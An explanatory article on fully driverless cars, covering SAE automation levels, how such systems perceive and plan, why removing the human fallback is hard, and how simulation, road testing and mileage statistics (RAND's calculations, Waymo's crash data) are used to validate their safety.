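# Fully driverless cars: why they are hard to build and how simulation is used to validate them

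## What is the difference between driver assistance and a driverless car?

A driverless car does all of the driving with no human supervising it. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car, works only within set conditions, such as the streets of one city in ordinary weather. Driver assistance can steer, brake or accelerate, but a human must supervise it at all times. Both can hold a lane, keep a gap to the car ahead and stop at a red light, so they look much alike on an uneventful trip. When something goes wrong, however, the makers of a driver-assistance system can count on a person in the driver's seat to catch its mistakes, while an ADS has to detect the trouble and deal with it alone.

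### The SAE levels

Most of the industry classifies automation using J3016, a standard published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. Its six levels describe how the work of driving is divided between the person and the car, although people often read them as grades of skill. The levels are sorted by who must notice and handle a failure.

| Level | What the automation does | Who must notice a failure | Who must handle it |
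|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | Human | Human |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Human | Human |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Human | Human |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in set conditions | Mainly the system | Human, when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Does the whole driving task wherever a human could | System | System |

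From Level 0 to Level 2, the car does more of the work, but the human's responsibility hardly changes. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 3, the human may look away from the road but must take over on request. The usual example is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in 2021 for slow motorway traffic. SAE counts Level 3 as an automated driving system (ADS) because nobody has to supervise it while it drives, but a licensed person must still sit in the driver's seat. In ordinary speech, "driverless car" means Level 4, and nobody offers Level 5.

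A level describes what a system is designed to do, not how well it does it. A shuttle that drives around a campus at walking pace with nobody on board is Level 4, while a very capable system that needs a watchful driver is Level 2. The level depends little on the model of car, as Tesla's Model Y shows. Private owners can use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is driver assistance. In Dallas, Model Y taxis have run around the clock with no safety monitor in the driver's seat since November 11, 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have supervising drivers because of California's rules, as Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

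### The driving task and its limits

SAE uses "driving task" to mean everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning maneuvers, and signaling. The term does not include choosing the destination or the route.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed the system for. An ODD might include the surface streets of Phoenix, day and night, but exclude snow. Operators can change the ODD. In November 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets after California barred its cars from freeways, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo kept carrying passengers on surface streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

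Fallback is whatever takes over when the system fails or leaves its ODD. At Level 2 and Level 3, that is the human. At Level 4, the ADS itself must bring the car to a safe stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. This is hard because the failed part may be the main computer or the brakes, so the car needs a second means of steering and stopping. Where the car stops also matters, because a stationary car on the shoulder is a much smaller hazard than one on a railroad crossing.

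Many situations are difficult for a driverless car even though nothing has failed. For example, a delivery truck may block the lane, so that the only way past is over a solid line. Operators handle such cases with remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise the car when the ADS cannot determine how to proceed. An assistant looks at the camera images and confirms that the car may cross the line, and the ADS then steers and brakes. In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance steers the car over a network link.

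Some people object to the word "autonomous" because of these staff. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT's AgeLab, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" with many human components behind the scenes. That is a fair description of the service as a whole, but the SAE level depends on whether the car needs a human to keep it safe while it is moving. A car that can stop and wait for advice does not need a human for that purpose.

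### One moment of driving

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second, when a woman steps out from behind a parked van 25 meters ahead. Under hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 meters per second squared, the car needs 13.8 meters to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). It covers the remaining 11.2 meters in 0.8 seconds, so detecting her, deciding to brake and applying the brakes must together take no longer than that.

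The first step is *sensing*. Cameras record shape and color. Many driverless cars also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed and works better in rain and fog. Tesla, by contrast, relies on cameras. The sensors provide only pixels and points, which the system still has to interpret.

*Perception* turns these into objects: a stationary van and a pedestrian at a particular distance, walking at a particular speed. The first few images may show only the pedestrian's shoulder and leg.

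*Prediction* estimates what each road user will do next. The woman may keep walking, freeze or jump back, and the software assigns a probability to each.

*Planning* then picks a path and a speed. Braking in lane may be enough. Swerving may be better, unless a cyclist is alongside.

*Control* converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects them as the car responds.

The cycle repeats many times a second, so a poor first guess may not matter if a better one follows quickly. But if the system classifies the woman 0.3 seconds too late, the car will still be travelling at roughly 27 km/h when it reaches her. If perception discards her as a reflection, the car will hit her even if prediction, planning and control all work perfectly, and no component will have reported a fault. A supervising driver might have seen her, but a remote assistant would have no time to help.

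### Modular and end-to-end systems

In a modular system, engineers build each of the five stages as separate software and specify the data that passes between them, typically a list of objects with positions and speeds. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, they can check the list to see whether perception reported an obstacle that was not there. They can also test the planner by itself by giving it an invented list. The disadvantage is that the list omits useful information. For example, a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder may help predict what the pedestrian will do next, but a list of positions and speeds does not include it.

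An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once to improve its driving, so nobody has to decide in advance which details to pass on. In its 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, Tesla described its city-street driving system as a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips. Mistakes are harder to trace in such a system because there may be no intermediate list to inspect.

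Few systems are purely one kind or the other. Waymo's blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a mixture. One part of the model fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time for quick reactions. A second part, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

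The parts exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns, and training signals run through the whole model as in an end-to-end design. But the model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road features, as a modular system would. Separate software on the car then checks each path the model proposes. Waymo presents this as better than a purely end-to-end or purely modular design, though the post includes no experiment comparing them.

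A simulator can test a modular planner using only moving boxes. To test an end-to-end network, it has to produce images, and lidar returns if the car uses lidar, realistic enough that the network responds as it would on a street.

### Validation and its three settings

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its written specification, and validate it by gathering evidence that it is fit for its purpose. For an ADS, that purpose is to drive unsupervised in its ODD without unreasonable risk. A car may meet its entire specification and still fail at a junction if the specification doesn't cover how to respond to a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

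Engineers validate driverless cars in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. In simulation, software replaces the road and the other road users, and sometimes the sensors and the car itself. Engineers can run a dangerous event thousands of times without injuring anyone, changing the speed or the light a little each time. How reliable the results are depends on how closely the simulated world matches the real one. On a closed track, the car, its brakes and its sensors are real, and engineers stage hazards with dummies and hired drivers. This is slow and covers only the hazards that engineers think to stage. On public roads everything is real, so a mistake could injure people. Engineers also cannot make rare events happen there, and may wait a very long time for one.

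Companies use all three, usually in stages. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's expansion into new places includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Road testing commonly starts with a safety driver, a trained employee at the wheel who is ready to intervene. Driverless rides for employees may come next, and then rides for the public. A car with a safety driver can be Level 4 by design, but its test miles are weaker evidence about driverless operation because a human could intervene.

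Software updates go through a similar process. Waymo uses an automated reviewer called the Critic to search records of driverless trips for poor driving. The company then generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and tests the result in simulation. It releases the update only if it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. Waymo says it runs simulations on a massive scale, but adds in the same post that no amount of simulation or supervised testing can reproduce what the cars encounter when driving without human supervision. This claim favors Waymo, which has more driverless miles than its American rivals, but it also concedes that the company's own simulator has limits.

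### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operated in 15 US cities in mid-November, Paoletto reports, and says it provides more than half a million rides a week. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to the news site Semafor, cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

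Waymo's cars are unevenly spread across cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates from around the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and a few dozen in Denver. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, which suggests that most of Waymo's passengers are in that state.

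Tesla's service is younger and harder to measure. Kothari writes that it covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, besides the supervised service in the Bay Area. The Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised by August, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Most of Tesla's taxis were ordinary Model Ys until it added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. By early December, the Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas. A crowd-sourced tracker put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles on December 2, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The fleet has driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, but Tesla did not make clear how many of them were unsupervised.

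By contrast, IT之家 reports that 1,507 Tesla driverless vehicles and 1,321 from Waymo were registered in Texas in mid-November, but warns that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. The warning seems justified, because Bloomberg's estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities total only about 500 cars, although they are about ten weeks older.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a four-seat vehicle with no steering wheel. It has offered free driverless rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and more than half a million people have ridden in its vehicles (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). On July 30, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, cleared Zoox to charge fares and to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox planned to start paid rides in Las Vegas in August (Inland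 News Today, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*). Only employees could ride in Santa Monica as of late November (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*).

The largest operator outside the United States is Baidu, the Chinese internet company that runs Apollo Go. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, a figure now over a year old. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis in China, and WeRide runs them in Abu Dhabi too.

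## Why is it hard to take the human driver out?

### Losing the fallback

Suppose a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year will have to step in about once a year, and may well think the system is excellent. A driverless fleet that drives a million miles a day with the same software will make 100 of those mistakes daily, with nobody at the wheel to correct them.

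Supervised driving hides how much the human contributes to safety. Suppose the software makes one mistake every 10,000 miles and the owner catches 99 out of 100. Together they make one uncorrected mistake per million miles, so engineers who remove the owner must make the software 100 times as reliable to match that. The share of mistakes that owners catch can also fall as mistakes become rarer. A supervisor has to know what normal behavior looks like, notice a departure from it and respond in time, and someone who has had nothing to correct for eleven months is likely to be looking elsewhere.

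The driver also handles hazards that engineers did not anticipate. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen argue that industry safety standards mainly address known hazards and assume a human supervises the vehicle. In their view, removing the driver greatly widens the safety problem, especially because the car operates in an open world, where no list of hazards is complete.

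### Many rare hazards

The obvious way to improve the software is to drive the car until the software fails, fix the fault and repeat. How well this works depends on how many different faults there are.

Imagine 1,000 types of hazard that the software handles badly, each of which a car meets once in 10 million miles on average. Together they cause a failure every 10,000 miles. In a one-million-mile test, the car meets each type 0.1 times on average, so the chance of missing any given type is e^−0.1, or about 90%. The test will produce around 100 failures from about 95 types, and the other 905 or so won't appear. If the engineers fix all 95 perfectly, the car will fail about every 11,000 miles instead of every 10,000.

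More driving would help in this example. After 46 million miles the engineers would have met 99% of the types, and fixing those would leave one failure per million miles. But Koopman worries that the real list of types may be far longer. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles and are then tested for a billion miles. One car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Testing turns up each of them about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The other car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Testing turns up about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

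Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning that each event is extremely unlikely but there are so many different ones that together they account for much of the risk. Both cars start with the same failure rate, but the first car's failures repeat, while nearly every failure of the second is new. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the cars and fixing each failure that occurs. The cars would also have to detect when they have met something new and cope with it.

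The shape of the tail is an assumption, and Koopman's 2018 slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The arithmetic also depends on every surprise being a separate fault that needs its own repair. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane doesn't need to be trained separately on sofas, ladders and mattresses. Much of the disagreement is about how far learned software generalizes in this way.

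Waymo thinks it can handle rare events. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes simulations in which other road users react to the car, so that engineers can discover and test some of the rarest events before a car meets them on the road. Waymo also repeatedly retrains its system with data from its driverless trips. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). If that is right, rare events have not made its service more dangerous than ordinary driving, at least for injuries and within its operational design domain.

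Koopman has answers to parts of this. In the 2018 slides, Koopman objects that simulation tests only what engineers have thought of, though generative simulators weaken that objection. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that retraining sometimes fails to remove a fault, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad habits harder to remove, and estimates in the essay that acceptable handling of rare events is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. That forecast is harder to accept than the underlying argument because it depends on how quickly software learns to generalize, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

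### Reading scenes and people

Many rare scenes contain only ordinary things. In one of Koopman's examples, a person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". A car may identify the person, the pole and the sign correctly in both cases and still take the wrong action.

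Gaps in the training data can also cause failures with common objects. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as something scarce in the training data, whether or not a human would find it unusual.

Vision-language models like Waymo's are one response because they add general knowledge from outside driving, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean. But Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning on their own, so they can only give hints to the faster software that drives the car. A model that takes several seconds to interpret a gesture can help a car waiting at a junction, but not a car that must brake within a second.

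Predicting people is harder still because what they do depends on what the car does. Suppose a driverless car needs to merge into dense traffic. If its planner assumes no one will let it in, the car waits indefinitely, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. If the planner assumes the next driver will yield, it will sometimes be wrong and cause a crash. Human drivers resolve this by edging forward and watching how others respond, or by making eye contact or waving. A driverless car can edge forward too, but it has no driver to make eye contact or wave.

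Driving customs also vary by place. Koopman mentions the "Pittsburgh left", in which drivers let an oncoming car turn left in front of them as the light changes to green. A driverless car that isn't designed to allow for this may start forward and hit the turning car.

### Detecting trouble and stopping safely

A driverless car can't slow down or request help unless its software detects that something is wrong, and machine learning is poorly suited to detecting this. A typical classifier divides its confidence among the categories it learned in training. If an object belongs to none of them, the classifier still gives it one of those labels, sometimes with a high score. Koopman calls knowing when to ask for help a huge technical challenge, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

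One remedy is a separate checker. In the design that Koopman described in 2018, a complex learned system proposes what to do, and simpler conventional software blocks anything outside a predefined safe region. The design relies on the checker alone for safety, so engineers can concentrate their most careful work on it. Waymo's path-checking software similarly applies the limits of physics and traffic law, although it uses AI itself. A checker can reject a path that runs into a known obstacle, but if it relies on the same perception system that missed an obstacle, it will approve a path into it. Koopman therefore singles out perception in his slides as uniquely difficult to assure.

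Even when the software detects a problem, stopping may be the wrong response. On a freeway at 105 km/h (29 meters per second), a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs about 104 meters to stop. If a driverless car halts in its lane just beyond a bend, a driver who can see only 80 meters ahead cannot stop before reaching it. A stationary car can also block an ambulance or trap people in a tunnel.

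Continuing to the shoulder avoids the danger of stopping in the lane, but the car has to cross a lane or two of traffic, and it may still have the fault that made it need to stop. If the rear-facing sensors have failed, the software has to weigh the danger of moving over without seeing behind the car against the danger of staying in the lane. The right choice depends on the road and the fault, so engineers can't simply program the car to stop whenever it is unsure.

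### The limits of remote assistance

Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of the industry, since people can supply the common sense that the software lacks. According to the essay, the software has to request help in time, and the assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call, such as whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit by the car. There must also be enough time and control to resolve the problem, and safeguards against the assistant's mistakes. If an assistant wrongly reports that a light is green, the car has little chance of correcting the error before it enters the junction.

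Time is the tightest constraint on remote assistance. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and a car at 50 km/h travels 139 meters in ten seconds. Remote assistance therefore suits a car that has already stopped or can safely wait.

A driverless fleet also needs enough remote assistants to handle many requests at once. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, according to company figures quoted in a forum thread, xnx's *Advice, not control* (2026). That ratio is good evidence that people are not secretly driving the cars, and it is ample if requests arrive separately. But if a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a city and 300 cars request help at once, the last cars will wait about four minutes, many of them in junctions, even if each request takes only a minute. Koopman urges operators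 to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars as well as give advice. In *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, Lambert (2026) counts five crashes in federal data in which a remote operator was driving. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV, and the operator drove it into the SUV at 0.4 mph. In Austin, another operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. In an earlier Austin crash, in July 2025, an operator drove over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.

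The data consists of crash reports, which is why every remote takeover in it ended in a collision, a fact Lambert stresses. Takeovers that went well would not appear in it, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many there were. The crashes do show that driving through a camera feed is difficult even at walking pace.

### One mistake across a whole fleet

Human drivers make different mistakes from one another. If 1,000 people drive through a badly marked construction zone, a few may take the wrong lane. If 1,000 cars with identical software drive through it under the same conditions, it's quite possible that all of them will take the wrong lane. According to Sataua, three Waymo cars entered the same freeway construction closure on November 5, 2026.

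*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) challenges statistical arguments from road testing, which usually rely on the assumption that failures are random and independent. Cars running the same software share the same defects, so a new road layout or a faulty update can cause many failures within hours. A low average crash rate therefore doesn't rule out many crashes in a single day. Shared software also allows one correction to reach every car overnight, whereas a city's human drivers can't be retrained that way.

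### Handing control back at Level 3

Level 3 looks like a compromise, because the human can read or watch a film but must take over when the system can't continue driving. How well this works depends on how quickly a distracted person can resume driving.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested how well drivers take over from an automated car in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each of the 57 drivers took over nine times on a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit. While the car drove, they watched a blue box change position and pressed a button whenever its position matched the one a set number of steps earlier. The researchers varied the difficulty of this task and put 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometer on the road. Seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead,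 which is 194 meters at 100 km/h, the simulator sounded three beeps and displayed a text warning. The driver then had to take control and change lanes.

Of 513 takeovers, 466 gave usable data. Drivers who understood the situation better responded faster, especially in their reflexes. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity (how far the driver's ability exceeded the demands of the situation), so a driver can take the wheel quickly and still steer badly. Drivers who have been watching a film for forty minutes may well do worse than these participants, who had practiced, drove on straight roads, and always got the warning 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started.

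Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Takeover time here ends at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so it excludes the rest of the maneuver. In one analysis of 520 cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. At 100 km/h, a car covers 76 meters in 2.72 seconds and 550 meters in 19.79. The distributions also have a long tail of slow responses, so a warning timed for the average driver leaves many people too little time.

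Drivers may treat an early takeover request as a false alarm, so a very long warning doesn't solve the problem. The review recommends warnings that adapt to the driver and the situation, an idea that the Delft study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) develops. The review also cautions that takeover times in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars. Takeovers also depend on the driver's abilities, which a carmaker can hardly test before selling a car. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main factor in whether drivers avoided a collision during takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

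Carmakers have been slow to introduce Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz raised the top speed of its Drive Pilot system on German motorways from 60 to 95 km/h in 2025, but in January 2026 Handelsblatt reported that the company was leaving it out of the updated S-Class because of low demand and high costs. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its Level 3 system because of cost, technical difficulty and doubtful demand. But in December 2025 China approved Level 3 cars from Changan and Arcfox for certain roads, at up to 50 and 80 km/h respectively, and General Motors has announced a system for 2028. The economics of Level 3 are difficult because the maker has to pay for much of the backup hardware of a driverless car, while the buyer still has to stay awake in the driver's seat.

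### Two routes to a driverless car

Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether a company can reach full autonomy by gradually improving driver assistance. Tesla sells private owners software that they must supervise, learns from their driving and is extending that software to driverless taxis. Waymo developed a driverless service directly and used trained safety drivers during testing.

In an August 2026 post, Waymo calls the incremental route a "false summit" because a human in the car can step in before the software's decisions have consequences. If an owner takes over before a confusing junction, nobody finds out what the software would have done there. Engineers can try to reconstruct the outcome in simulation, but Waymo does not consider that a full substitute.

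Tesla's case rests mainly on scale, which is a serious answer to the problem of rare events. Its supervised software had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. If each subscriber uses it for only ten miles a day, the fleet covers 17 million miles daily, and a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles turns up once or twice a day. Owners also drive almost everywhere, so the software is used on more varied roads than a taxi fleet in 15 cities. Tesla's supporters argue that once its software generalizes, it will work across the country and quickly overtake Waymo, though Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reports no clear evidence of this.

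Large numbers of miles driven under human supervision help most with finding hazards. They are weaker evidence that the car can handle those hazards without a human, so Tesla has to gather that evidence from driverless operation, as Waymo does. Waymo acknowledges that it relied heavily on data from human driving until its driverless miles overtook that data, so the two companies' approaches overlap.

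The companies also differ over software. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favor end-to-end networks. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Waymo has far more driverless experience than these rivals, but Axios points out that it would also benefit if regulators adopted standards that favor a long record.

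### Cameras and lidar

Tesla's taxis rely on cameras. The company reasons that human drivers manage with their eyes, and that cameras are cheap enough to put in every car it sells. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argued on X in August 2025 that extra sensors make driving more dangerous, because the software has to choose between conflicting readings when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras.

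Waymo replies that each sensor covers weaknesses of the others. Lidar is particularly useful for strange objects, because a reflected laser pulse shows that something is there even if no classifier can identify it. A camera-only system has to infer distance from images, which it may do wrongly for an object unlike any in its training data.

Suppose cameras miss one obstacle in 1,000 and lidar independently misses one in 1,000. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects something, it misses only one obstacle in a million. But it also brakes for every false alarm from either sensor, and braking suddenly for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but it misses about two obstacles in 1,000. Musk has therefore raised a real engineering problem, but software can weigh each sensor according to the conditions instead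 of following either rule. The one-in-a-million figure is also too optimistic, because heavy rain can impair cameras and lidar at the same time.

Thirumalai said Waymo's models had much better visibility with all three sensors than with one or more removed. Waymo's post gives no measurements, and the test covered only Waymo's models, which may rely on lidar in ways that a system designed without it would not. The case for using all three sensors favors Waymo's approach for a service that must work in poor visibility, but it doesn't establish that cameras alone can never be enough.

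### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla's taxis began running in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and the company started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In July, Tesla's AI chief claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) put the total at 1 million by early September, and 苏 put it at almost 2 million by the end of that month. Kothari reported 10 million autonomous miles in December, but that figure may include supervised driving.

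*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in federal data from May through September, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One of the August or September crashes put someone in the hospital. The word "notable" mattered in Tesla's July claim because crashes had already happened by then.

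Tesla's mileage figures suggest that its driverless cars are crashing less often per mile, although Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage. The cars had nine crashes in roughly 400,000 miles by the end of July, or about one per 45,000 miles, and fifteen over the next 1.6 million miles, or about one per 107,000. This is weak evidence of improvement because there were few crashes, the mileage comes from Tesla, and late reports could change the count. Neither rate allows a fair comparison with human drivers, whose low-speed scrapes mostly go unreported. The count also includes crashes in which remote staff were driving or other people may have been at fault.

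Tesla's Cybercab entered service in Austin on September 3 and had eight crashes in about two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. 苏 reports that the federal regulator has sent Tesla 21 requests for information about how it certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Musk has repeatedly postponed similar targets. Private cars would be a harder test than taxis because Tesla can limit its taxis to chosen areas and inspect them regularly, while owners drive wherever they like and may leave a camera dirty.

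## Can road mileage alone prove that a driverless car is safe?

The most direct way to judge a driverless car's safety is to let it drive and compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. How far it has to drive depends mainly on how rare the outcome being measured is. In 2013, there were only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a driverless fleet could cover tens of millions of miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

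### Miles without a failure

Suppose that a car fails at a constant rate of λ times per mile, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of no failures in n miles is then e^(−λn). If the car has driven n miles without a failure, an analyst can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of λ for which such a clean record had less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains possible:

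λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3.00 / n

Engineers need about 275 million miles without a death to show that a driverless car kills no more often than human drivers did in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's whole test fleet at the time had 55 cars.

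Driving 275 million miles without a death is a hard test to pass. It is meant to screen out cars that are as dangerous as human drivers, and such a car would have only a 5% chance of passing. But even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

### When failures do occur

The test can continue after a death, but the cars must drive farther. The analyst now looks for the death rate at which there would have been a 5% chance of seeing at most one death, and the 3.00 in the formula becomes 4.74. It becomes 6.30 for two deaths and 7.75 for three. The required distance rises from 275 million miles to 435 million after one death, 578 million after two and 711 million after three.

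Showing that a car is better than human drivers by a given margin takes longer still. If λ_h is the human rate and λ_c is the car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ_c × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_h − λ_c))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. Kalra and Paddock give these distances:

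| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Demonstrating a 5% reduction in deaths takes 215 billion miles of driving, but larger improvements take far fewer. An 80% reduction takes about 580 million miles, based on an exact calculation, which is more accurate than the formula when failures are few. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet that prevents most injuries can demonstrate this within a few million miles.

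### Waymo's record

Driverless fleets have since outgrown RAND's hypothetical 100 cars. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Tangermann's *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It’s Almost Comical* puts the total a year earlier at 96 million, so the cars drove nearly two thirds of their miles in the year to June 2026.

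Waymo publishes the percentage difference from human drivers and the number of crashes avoided. The crash counts follow from those two figures:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Chance alone cannot explain these gaps. If the human figures are exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85% for injury crashes and from about 85% to 99% for serious ones. The second interval is wider because it is based on only three crashes.

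The reductions also vary by type of crash. Injury crashes are down 96% at intersections and 93% for those involving pedestrians, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. All three reductions are statistically significant. Among crashes that set off an airbag, head-on collisions (9 against 13 expected) and secondary collisions (19 against 30) do not differ significantly from the human rate. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but it has driven too little there for this to show much. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none.

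### Building the human benchmark

The "expected" column is an estimate, and much of the argument over Waymo's figures is about how the company calculates it. Its researchers start with police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, because Waymo has driven few freeway miles.

The comparison must also count the same thing for driverless cars and human drivers. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles in a crash, so the human rate must also count vehicles. For the whole United States in 2022, Waymo cites 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

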